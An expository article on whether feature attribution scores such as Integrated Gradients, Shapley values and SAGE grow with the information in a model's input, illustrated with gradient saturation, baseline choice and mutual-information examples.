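# Do feature attribution scores grow with the information in the input?

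## What it would mean for importance scores to track information

Feature attribution is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a trained model and an input, and gives each part of the input, called a feature, an attribution score for how much it contributed to the output. A feature can be a pixel, a word, a column of a table, or a whole soundtrack. People commonly read a high score as a sign that the feature is informative. This suggests that scores should rise when the input becomes more informative, but whether they do depends on the method, the model, and the kind of information added.

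Sarcasm detection is a convenient case because the words, the voice and the face can all matter. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts several modalities (types of input, such as text, sound and images), on clips from English-language sitcoms. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives sarcastic and sincere clips equal weight. The model scored 53.9 with transcripts alone, 61.8 with sound added, and 62.2 with video frames added as well.

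If someone had computed attribution scores at each step, it is unclear how they should have changed. The transcript's score might stay the same, since the transcript never changed. But a recording of speech also contains the words, so perhaps some of the transcript's credit should move to the sound. The video frames added 0.4 points and reached only 51.0 by themselves, about what guessing would give, so perhaps their score should be close to zero. The Chinese half of the study is even harder to interpret. On clips of stand-up comedy, the same three steps gave 58.4, 54.8 and 56.3. Detection got worse when sound was added to the transcript, because the larger input corrected 34 errors, all sarcastic lines the model had missed, but introduced 43 new ones, all sincere lines it now labelled sarcastic.

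### How attribution methods arrive at a score

Most methods measure a feature's contribution against a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information". The scores can depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), the method Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. Against a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. The model, the prediction and the sum of the scores are the same in both cases. The sum equals the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness that many popular methods have.

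Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output would change if the feature moved a little. They take little compute, but a feature that matters can get a score near zero if the output is flat at that point.

Path methods add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients, the best known, uses a straight line and multiplies each feature's average gradient along that line by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values.

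Removal methods take a feature away and measure how much worse the model does. In an ablation study the experimenter trains a new model without the feature; in a permutation test they keep the model and shuffle the feature's values among the examples. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, point out that ablation makes two perfectly correlated features look unimportant even if both predict the target well, because a model trained without one can still use the other.

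Shapley values address that difficulty by averaging a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. With text, sound and video there are six orders, and the sound gets credit for what it adds to nothing, to the text, to the video, and to both. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) treats SHAP, the standard Shapley method in machine learning, and Integrated Gradients as two versions of one idea, which is to follow a path from a reference state to the actual input. SHAP reveals each feature in a single jump, while Integrated Gradients moves continuously.

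Norm-based scores measure the length (norm) of a vector inside the network. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) applied such scores to attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines the vectors of the words in a text. Researchers had been judging importance by the weights that multiply these vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues instead measured the length of each vector after the multiplication. They found that the markers separating passages contributed little in the model BERT, despite their large weights, because their vectors were short. In *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024) score whole modalities by the length of the weight vectors in the layer where the modalities merge. These lengths need no baseline, and they don't necessarily add up to the change in the output.

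### What counts as information, and four ways to add it

Information theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. Entropy measures the uncertainty about a target *Y* in bits: *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a feature and the target is the average amount by which knowing the feature lowers that uncertainty: *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*). Conditional mutual information is the average amount by which knowing a feature lowers the uncertainty that remains once other features are known: *I*(*X*₂; *Y* | *X*₁) = *H*(*Y* | *X*₁) − *H*(*Y* | *X*₁, *X*₂).

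Suppose half of all clips are sarcastic, so the initial uncertainty about whether a clip is sarcastic is 1 bit. A detector that uses the voice is right 90% of the time. It leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, so its mutual information with the target is 0.53 bits. A second detector uses the face and is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the voice detector's. The two agree on 82% of clips, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. On the other 18% they disagree, and both answers are equally likely. With both detectors, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.26 bits. The face detector therefore provides 0.53 bits alone but only 0.21 bits once the voice detector's output is known. Both figures are correct measures of its information, so a score that "tracks information" has to track one of them or some mixture.

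An experimenter can make an input more informative in several ways. The simplest is to strengthen the signal in an existing feature. If the voice detector improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, for example, its mutual information with the target rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits. The other ways all add another feature, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives a small example circuit for each. In the first, the target has four equally likely states and each of two features determines a different bit of it, so each feature gives 1 bit alone and the two give 2 bits together. In the second, both features determine the same bit. In the third, the target is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing either feature alone leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing both determines it completely.

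| What the experimenter adds | Bits about the target before | Bits after | Bits the new feature carries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger signal in one feature | 0.53 | 0.92 | no new feature |
| An independent feature | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A copy of an existing feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A feature useful only with its partner (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A copy looks as informative as the original but adds nothing to the total, while the XOR partner looks uninformative alone but supplies all the information once the other feature is known. Features that make independent mistakes can still carry overlapping information, as the voice and face detectors do, because there is only one bit about sarcasm to find. The information in Griffith and Koch's two features adds up in full because the target holds two bits and each feature gives a different one.

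Real inputs mix these cases. A sitcom's soundtrack partly duplicates the transcript, since Qwen2.5-Omni can transcribe speech, but it also carries tone of voice, which the transcript lacks. Some of the soundtrack's value appears only in combination with the transcript. For example, whether "Oh, that's just great" is sincere or sarcastic depends on whether the delivery fits the words.

### Absolute size, share and rank

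The claim that a score "went up" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the score's absolute size, its share of the total, or its rank. If a method gives the transcript 3 and the sound 1, and with a better recording gives both 3, the transcript's absolute score is unchanged. But its share of the total has dropped from 75% to 50%, and its rank has gone from first place to a tie.

Shares are popular for comparing modalities, but they cannot grow for every feature at once. *MM-SHAP* (2022), a Shapley-based measure for models that combine images and text, defines the image's share as 100 minus the text's share. If the image and text both become twice as informative, both shares may stay the same. An experiment that reports only shares can therefore show whether one input's score grew relative to the other's, but not whether scores as a whole rise with information.

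Ranks discard even more, because they leave out the sizes of the scores. For this reason, *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which compares methods on relational databases, looks at score sizes separately from rankings. Most of the methods gave very low scores to nearly all columns and high scores to a select few, a pattern that a ranking hides. The study first rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes the methods comparable but also sets the top column's score to 1 however much information that column carries. Rankings can also differ between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between such explanations was below 0.5.

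That leaves absolute size as the natural reading for a question about growth. But absolute size is measured in the units of the output, which may be a probability, a loss or a raw score, and changing the model can change the scale. *Shapley in Context* (2026) concludes that Shapley values can't be used to directly compare different features in different models, such as gross margin in a model of Amazon and earnings in a model of Tesla. Since an experimenter often has to train a new model for each level of information, it is safer to follow one feature across models than to compare different features across them.

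### Information in the data and information the model uses

One reason to expect scores to follow information is that people use them to find out what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trace this expectation to cases like a classifier of horses and cars whose attribution maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was informative because it was more common in one class, and the maps seemed to show that the model was using it as a shortcut. That inference assumes that features with high scores contain information about the target, as Clark and colleagues say the field generally does. Another reason is that researchers want to use scores to compare data sources. Varshneya and colleagues want relevance scores that reveal which modalities matter, and which are spurious, in fields such as genetics where the interactions between inputs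 are themselves the object of study. A few methods also define their scores in terms of information. *MCIR* (2026) computes its score from conditional mutual information, and gives zero to a feature whose information its neighbours already supply in full.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) turns the assumption into a formal test called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it gives a significant non-zero score has a statistical association with the target. This is a weak requirement, because it only rules out scores for features with no information and doesn't require scores to be proportional to information. Yet a wide range of popular methods fail it, usually because of suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the target by themselves but help a model remove noise from another feature. For example, a microphone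 that picks up only the hum of the room is useless by itself for detecting sarcasm, but its signal can be subtracted from the main recording to remove the hum.

A positive score for the hum is a mistake if scores should follow mutual information, since the hum alone has 0 bits. It is not a mistake if they should follow conditional mutual information, because the hum reduces uncertainty once the main recording is known. The suppressor is in the same position as the XOR partner, and much of the dispute over it is about which quantity the score should follow.

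More fundamentally, scores can fail to track information because an attribution method explains a model, and the model may not use all the information in its input. Adding a feature cannot reduce the input's mutual information with the target, and an ideal predictor could ignore any feature that didn't help. Actual models are not ideal predictors, as the Chinese comedy clips showed. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) found a similar gap with 214 statements from German television. Of the single modalities, sound gave human listeners the strongest cue, whereas models did best on text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a macro-F1 of 81.7 from the transcript, 67.0 from the sound and 86.9 from both, but adding video lowered it to 83.4. A low attribution score for the soundtrack would not mean that the attribution method had failed, because the model extracted little of the information in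 the recording.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the choice can arise within a single method. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). They then computed two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version fills in missing features without regard to their correlation with the known ones, and it gave BMI a score of zero because the model doesn't use it. The observational version fills them in according to those correlations, and it gave BMI a score above zero because BMI provides information about the features the model does use.

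Chen and colleagues say the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the model's output, and in their test on loan data the interventional scores were a much better guide to that. A biologist looking for genes wants to learn about the data. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational scores recovered more of the true genes because those scores spread credit over correlated features that the model had dropped. Whether a feature's score grows with its information can therefore depend on which kind of score is used. If BMI measurements became more precise, only the observational score could reflect the improvement.

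Importance scores could stay flat as the information in the input increases, even if the model uses everything available. The model's output may already have levelled off, so that further evidence barely changes it. The target may have no uncertainty left to remove. For example, whether a line is sarcastic is only one bit of information, and filming the speaker with more cameras can't increase that. Or redundant features may split the credit for the same bit, so that each feature's score shrinks as copies are added, even though the input has lost no information.

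## Gradient methods: scores that flatten when the output flattens

A model's output can level off while the evidence in its input keeps growing. The gradient is then near zero even though the feature matters to the output, a problem researchers call gradient saturation.

### Two functions that level off

The standard example, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is a network with one input, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1.

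When x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, because a small change in x there doesn't change the output. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, is also 0, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

Sarpong and Commey use a function that levels off gradually, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x). At x = 1 the output is 0.993 higher than at the baseline of 0, but the gradient is only 0.034. If x stands for the amount of evidence, gradient × input shrinks as evidence increases past x = 0.2, which is worse than flattening. It drops from 0.368 at x = 0.2 to 0.034 at x = 1, while the output climbs from 0.632 to 0.993.

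### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated Gradients gets round this by averaging. If x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the way travelled from there to the input x, the score of feature *i* is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. For the exponential function, the integral is 1 − exp(−5), or about 0.993. Each score equals the change in that function's output.

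Integrated gradients scores sum to the total change in the output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. As α increases from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x, and the output changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate over the path gives both the total change in the output and the sum of the scores.

The argument needs a reasonably smooth function. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) stated it for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, but *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase, for example, climbs from 0 to 1 although its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A simpler example is max(x, y), which has no partial derivatives where x = y, and the straight path from (0, 0) to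 (1, 1) consists entirely of such points.

Completeness also limits how scores can grow. With one feature, the score is F(x) − F(x′), so the response curve has the same shape as the output, and its slope is the ordinary gradient. Integrated Gradients was meant to overcome near-zero gradients, but its response curve is still flat wherever the gradient is near zero. In the ReLU example, the score is 1 at both x = 2 and x = 200.

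In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that if the output depends on a single feature, any complete method that gives zero to irrelevant features must give that feature exactly F(x) − F(x′). The feature's score therefore flattens when the output does under any such method.

With several features, one feature's score can grow even when the output stays flat. Consider 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½ at the input (1, 1), and scores of ¾ and ¼ at (3, 1). The output is 1 in both cases, so the first feature's score could grow only if the second's fell.

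### How soon real networks flatten

Sundararajan and colleagues checked in 2016 whether real networks behave like these toy functions. They took GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, and 30 random photographs from ImageNet. They multiplied every pixel by α and raised α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The output for the top class flattened in all 30 cases, in most of them at about α = 0.2.

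The output flattened even for photographs with a final score well below 1, and so did the raw scores that the softmax step turns into probabilities. Near-certainty therefore does not fully explain the flattening.

The gradients at the full image were a correspondingly poor guide to which pixels mattered. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, most of the pixels with large gradients lay above the camera or to its left. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.997.

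In other networks, the output flattened later on the path. For 25 molecules in a drug-discovery network, it was flat only over the last tenth. The third test used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Its predictions also flattened near the end of the path, when the preceding words were almost at full strength. After "the shareholders claimed more", the LSTM gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, but Integrated Gradients gave it a score of 0.66, and the scores of all four words added up to 0.53.

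A photograph at a fifth of its brightness still shows the same camera, so these curves do not plot output against information. Sundararajan and colleagues' explanation is more relevant to information. They conjectured that a feature's gradient saturates only after the network has learned the feature well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. If they were right, the inputs with the clearest evidence would tend to have the smallest gradients.

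### What the flat stretch contributes

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that Integrated Gradients got larger scores from the part of the path where the output was nearly flat than from the part where it rose. They split the path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its change and computed scores for each part separately, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three image classifiers. For Inception-v3, the split came on average 28% of the way along the path, and the scores from the flat part had a norm about 2.5 times that of the scores from the rising part. The ratio was 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19.

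Completeness means that the scores from the flat stretch add up to only 10% of the output difference. Individual scores can still be large because positive and negative scores cancel. The output stays flat as long as the pixels' contributions balance at each step, and a pixel's contributions can accumulate over the many steps in the stretch.

Completeness fixes the sum of the signed scores but not the sum of their absolute values, which can keep rising after the output has stopped rising. A researcher who drops the signs before adding up the pixels, as people often do when they draw a heatmap, could therefore see the total grow when the model's output doesn't.

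Miglani and colleagues proposed Split IG, which keeps only the part of the path where the output rises. They compared how the output fell when they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and when they removed the lowest-scoring ones first. A larger gap means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 with Split IG and 0.249 with Integrated Gradients, and the other two classifiers showed smaller gains. Split IG scores also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. But the scores always sum to 90% of the output difference, so Split IG flattens exactly where Integrated Gradients does.

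### Networks built by hand

With a trained network, nobody knows for certain which features deserve a high score. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoids this problem by using networks whose weights were all set by hand. One network reads a string of letters and reports whether it contains an *a* with a *b* somewhere after it, or any of three similar pairs. It uses internal counters, and a parameter *u* sets how far a counter moves at each step and how saturated the network is.

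Hao raised *u* from 0.6 to 64 with the string *accb* as input. The raw score for the correct answer rose from 0.15 to 0.76, levelling off at about *u* = 8, where gradient × input became zero for every letter. Integrated Gradients still gave non-zero scores at *u* = 64, but its heatmaps for *u* = 8, 16 and 64 looked different, even though the counter steps in these three networks differ by less than 0.001.

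Another of Hao's networks reads a string of brackets and predicts which bracket must close next. The answer depends on the last unclosed bracket, but every gradient method, including Integrated Gradients, gave every bracket a score of zero. Hao attributes this to extreme saturation. Completeness should rule out all-zero scores when the output changes, but it holds for the exact integral, which a computer approximates by sampling the gradient at a limited number of points. If the output jumps between two of those points, the jump adds nothing to the scores, which may be what happened here.

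The study's most striking results are for a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the input. Hao applied it to a network that checks whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s, and varied a parameter *m* that sets how fully the network's gates (internal switches) open. As *m* increased from 4 to 11, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%, and the proportion of strings with blank heatmaps from 0.2% to 98.7%.

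Hao counted scores as "blank" only in the opening part of a string that contains equally many *a*s and *b*s, where the counter returns to zero. Hao argues that LRP scores vanish there because the counter is near zero, and that fully open gates bring it closer to exactly zero. The better networks therefore got emptier heatmaps, but this is not evidence about vanishing gradients.

### Giving some parts of the path more weight

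Split IG counts the gradients before the cut in full and drops the rest. Integrated Decision Gradients (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) makes the weighting gradual by multiplying each gradient by the slope of the output at that point on the path, so flat stretches contribute nothing.

This method loses completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference in output. Walker and colleagues say that their method keeps this property, but by their formula the scores add up to the integral of the *squared* slope. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) show that if the gradients are weighted by any function g(α), the sum falls short of the output difference by ∫₀¹ (1 − g(α)) F′(α) dα, where F′ is the slope of the output along the path. This gap is generally not zero unless the weight is 1 wherever the output changes.

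Their own method averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines spread along the path. With evenly spread baselines, this is the same as weighting each gradient by α, so gradients near the input count most. This weighting cuts the variance due to gradient noise to a third. The scores then add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path.

It is easy to work out what each method gives for f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) with a baseline of 0:

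| Score | x = 0.2 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients (equals the output difference) | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Split IG, cut at 90% | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.43 | 1.24 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Path-sampled Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Integrated Decision Gradients is the only method here whose score keeps growing. It doubles from x = 1 to x = 2, although the output has almost stopped rising, so someone who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that the model responds to every additional unit of evidence. The score doubles because the path is twice as long, so the same rise takes up half as much of it and is twice as steep, and the formula squares the steepness. Path-sampled scores shrink for a related reason: on a longer path, more of the points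 have an output close to the final one, so the average output is closer to it too.

The weighted methods can still find the right pixels. In Murphy and Shrestha's comparison on ResNet-50, Integrated Decision Gradients placed 61% of its positive scores on the object in the photograph, compared with 52% for Integrated Gradients. The weighting helps locate the evidence, but the size of the score no longer measures how much the output changed.

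### Paths that reveal information

Other methods change the path itself, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features with small gradients first, Blur Integrated Gradients gradually sharpens a blurred image, and others restrict the path to images that a generative model could produce. Any smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same total, so these methods can change how the total is divided among the features but not when it flattens.

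Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG (2026), replaces the points on the path with probability distributions. Each pixel starts as random noise, which then shrinks and centres on the pixel's actual value, while the method tracks the network's average output over random samples. For tabular data, the path starts with 99% of each feature's entropy remaining and ends with 5%.

Moving along the tabular path is closer to adding information than brightening an image is, because it reduces uncertainty about the feature's own value. But knowing that value may help little in predicting the target. The distributions also treat features as independent, so the path doesn't account for redundancy among them.

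The change makes the scores depend less on the model's response far from the input being explained. Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in a two-dimensional function around a circle while explaining the output at one fixed point. The Integrated Gradients scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point, even though the bump was far from the point. Reveal-IG's scores changed less. On photographs, its scores accumulated mostly late in the path, when the distributions were already close to the image, whereas those from Integrated Gradients accumulated mostly early.

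The sizes of the scores also became somewhat more accurate. In one test, Murphy and Shrestha removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the sum of the pixels' scores predicted the change in output. On ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.02 for Integrated Gradients and 0.08 for Reveal-IG, which is still very weak. Reveal-IG took about seven times as long to compute an explanation.

Reveal-IG is complete in a modified sense, because its scores add up to the change in the *average* output between the first distribution and the last. If that average levels off as the evidence grows, the sum of the scores levels off too.

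### When scores would grow in proportion

There is a setting in which complete scores do grow steadily. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider any attribution method that is complete, gives zero to features the model ignores, and is linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. They prove that for a smooth model, the scores equal

∇F(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + a remainder,

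where x₀ can be any reference point and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. In other words, every such method is gradient × input, measured from the baseline, plus a correction. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2. Here *d* is the number of features, *M* is the model's greatest curvature, and *L* says how strongly the scores can react to a change in the model.

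In a linear model, *M* is zero and the remainder disappears. Each score is then a constant times the feature's distance from the baseline, so doubling the distance doubles the score.

But the score is proportional to information only if the distance is too. That is plausible for a feature such as a count of independent witnesses. It is false for the voice detector from the sarcasm example if the detector outputs only 0 or 1, because a more accurate detector still outputs 0 or 1. The detector's score can grow only if someone retrains the model and the new model gives the detector a larger weight.

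The bound is not very informative for models that saturate. For 1 − exp(−5x) between 0 and 1, the greatest curvature is 25 and *L* is 2, so the remainder could be as large as 25. The actual gap at x = 1 between the complete score and gradient × input is 0.96, which is nearly the whole score. The bound also grows with the number of features, and a standard ImageNet input has about 150,000. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but a slightly smoothed kink has very high curvature.

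Some networks with kinks still have outputs that scale in proportion to their inputs. A ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that units normally add to their inputs) has the same gradient all along the line from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* describes training image classifiers of this kind. Doubling every pixel value in such a network's input doubles all the scores for the raw output, even though the image contains no more information.

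### The choice of baseline and output

Integrated Gradients scores reflect only the changes in output between the baseline and the input. In the ReLU example, an input of 2 scores 1 against a baseline of 0 but scores 0 against a baseline of 1, where the output has already reached its maximum. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes the same problem for a ReLU unit that has not yet switched on. If the whole path from baseline to input stays in the flat region, every score is zero, even though the output would change just outside it.

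These zeros are consistent with completeness, because the output is the same at the baseline and the input. But a response curve can then be flat merely because the experimenter chose an unsuitable baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. When the output is a probability, this leaves the scores the most room to rise.

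The choice of output matters as much. If the output is a probability, the total can never exceed 1. Miglani and colleagues trace the flattening to the gradient of the probability *S*, which, leaving aside the effect of the other classes, is the gradient of the raw score multiplied by *S*(1 − *S*). That factor is 0.09 when *S* is 0.9 and about 0.001 when *S* is 0.999, so the gradient of the probability shrinks even if the raw score keeps rising at a steady rate.

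Explaining the raw score or the log-odds instead removes this ceiling, but the network's output may still level off. Miglani and colleagues plotted the raw score of Inception-v3 as a plain grey image gradually changed into a photograph of a harvester. The score rose for about the first third of the path, then stayed nearly constant.

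## Scores measured in bits: a fixed total to divide

An attribution method can measure how much each feature improves a model's predictions across a whole data set, instead of explaining the model's output for one input. Under certain conditions, the scores are mutual information, measured in bits. They then have a maximum, because no set of features can remove more uncertainty about the target than there was at the start.

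### From prediction loss to mutual information

Covert and colleagues proved this for SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), the method they introduced in 2020. SAGE computes one Shapley score per feature for the whole data set. The value of a subset *S* of the features is the amount by which knowing them lowers the model's average loss:

v(S) = (average loss with no features) − (average loss with the features in S).

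To find the loss with only some features, SAGE averages the model's predictions over the values the missing features are likely to take, given the known ones. This is called conditional sampling.

Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gave it a probability of ½ loses 1 bit, and a model that gave it a probability of 1 loses nothing. The proof then has four steps:

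1. The classifier with the lowest average loss outputs the true probability of each answer given all the features, p(y | x).
2. Averaging these probabilities over the missing features gives p(y | x_S), which is the best possible prediction from the features in *S* alone.
3. The average loss of that prediction is H(Y | X_S), the uncertainty that remains once those features are known. With no features, it is H(Y).
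4. The value of the subset is therefore v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S).

Adding feature *i* to *S* raises the value by I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S), the conditional mutual information. With *d* features in total, the SAGE score is

φᵢ = Σ_S w_S I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S), where w_S = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over all subsets that don't contain feature *i*, and the weights add up to 1. The score is therefore a weighted average of the information the feature adds about Y when different subsets of the other features are known, from none of them to all of them. No score can be negative, and the scores add up to I(Y; X), the information the whole input provides about Y.

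That total cannot exceed H(Y), the entropy of the target. For a yes-or-no question the limit is 1 bit, and for a choice between 1,000 equally likely classes it is just under 10 bits. The scores cannot add up to more than this, however many features are included. The norms of weight vectors have no such limit, and can keep growing when there is no more information about the target to gain.

SAGE scores also don't depend on the units of a feature. Covert and colleagues give the example of gene counts and their logarithms. If a model makes the same predictions from either, the scores are the same. With Integrated Gradients, switching from counts to logarithms can change how the total is divided among the features, because a straight path between two sets of counts is not a straight path between their logarithms.

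### Where the link to bits breaks

The proof assumes an optimal classifier, cross-entropy loss and conditional sampling.

If the classifier is not optimal, its average loss is H(Y | X) plus a penalty equal to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If the model's average prediction matches the base rate, the scores then add up to I(Y; X) minus the penalty. The penalty can be larger than the information. For example, a clue that gives the right answer to a balanced yes-or-no question 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits. If a model always assigns 90% probability to the clue's answer, the clue's score is −0.10 bits.

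Covert and colleagues show something similar with data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. They kept the trained model but added one to the month number in the test data. The new number still identifies the month, so it carries the same information, but its SAGE score dropped sharply because the model was trained on the original numbering.

With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the value of a subset is the variance it explains, Var(E[Y | X_S]), in squared units of the target. The variance of *Y* still limits the scores, but they need not grow in proportion to information. Suppose Y = βX + noise, where *X* and the noise are both normal with variance 1. As β goes from 1 to 2 to 4, the score of *X* goes from 1 to 4 to 16, while its mutual information with *Y* goes from 0.50 to 1.16 to 2.04 bits.

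A feature can carry information and still score zero. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a target whose average depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. The second feature is informative because it shows how likely extreme values are. But the model with the lowest squared error predicts only the average, so it ignores the second feature.

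The last assumption, conditional sampling, is hard to satisfy in practice, because it requires the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones. Covert and colleagues' own experiments used marginal sampling, which draws the missing features without regard to the known ones. They point out that this loses the connection to mutual information, because the averaged model is no longer the best predictor from the known features.

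Marginal sampling leaves the total unchanged but can divide it very differently. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, explained the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃ on data in which x₁ and an unused feature, x₂, had a correlation of 0.8. The scores measure how well the features predict the model's output, using squared error. With conditional sampling, the exact scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2.72, 1.28 and 1. With marginal sampling, they are 4, 0 and 1. Both sets add up to 5, but only conditional sampling gives x₂ credit for the information it carries about x₁.

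Estimates of the conditional scores become less reliable as features become closer to copies of each other. When Gnasso raised the correlation between two features to 0.9, the 95% confidence intervals for their scores contained the true values in only 73% and 68% of the simulations.

### Independent clues to a yes-or-no question

The entropy limit's effect is easiest to see in an example where all three assumptions hold. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" half the time, and several clues are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors.

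With one clue, the best classifier gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer the clue points to. If the clue is right, the loss falls by 0.485 bits, from 1 to 0.515. If it is wrong, the loss rises by 0.737 bits, from 1 to 1.737. The average reduction is 0.7 × 0.485 − 0.3 × 0.737 = 0.119 bits, which is the clue's mutual information with the answer.

Two clues agree 58% of the time, and when they do they are right 84.5% of the time, which leaves 0.623 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree they cancel out, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.58 × 0.623 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.781 bits, so the two clues together carry 0.219 bits. The second clue adds 0.100 bits, a little less than the first, and the third, fourth and fifth add 0.086, 0.075 and 0.066.

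Five clues therefore carry about 0.45 bits, not 5 × 0.119 = 0.59. Since the clues are interchangeable, SAGE divides the total equally:

| Clues | Total information (bits) | SAGE score of each clue (bits) | Log-odds if all agree | Probability if all agree | Gain in probability per clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.109 | 1.69 | 0.845 | 0.172 |
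| 3 | 0.305 | 0.102 | 2.54 | 0.927 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.381 | 0.095 | 3.39 | 0.967 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.089 | 4.24 | 0.986 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.678 | 0.068 | 8.47 | 0.9998 | 0.050 |

Adding four other clues lowers the first clue's score by a quarter, from 0.119 to 0.089, even though the information in the input nearly quadruples. The score falls because the first clue, though unchanged, overlaps with more of what the other clues provide.

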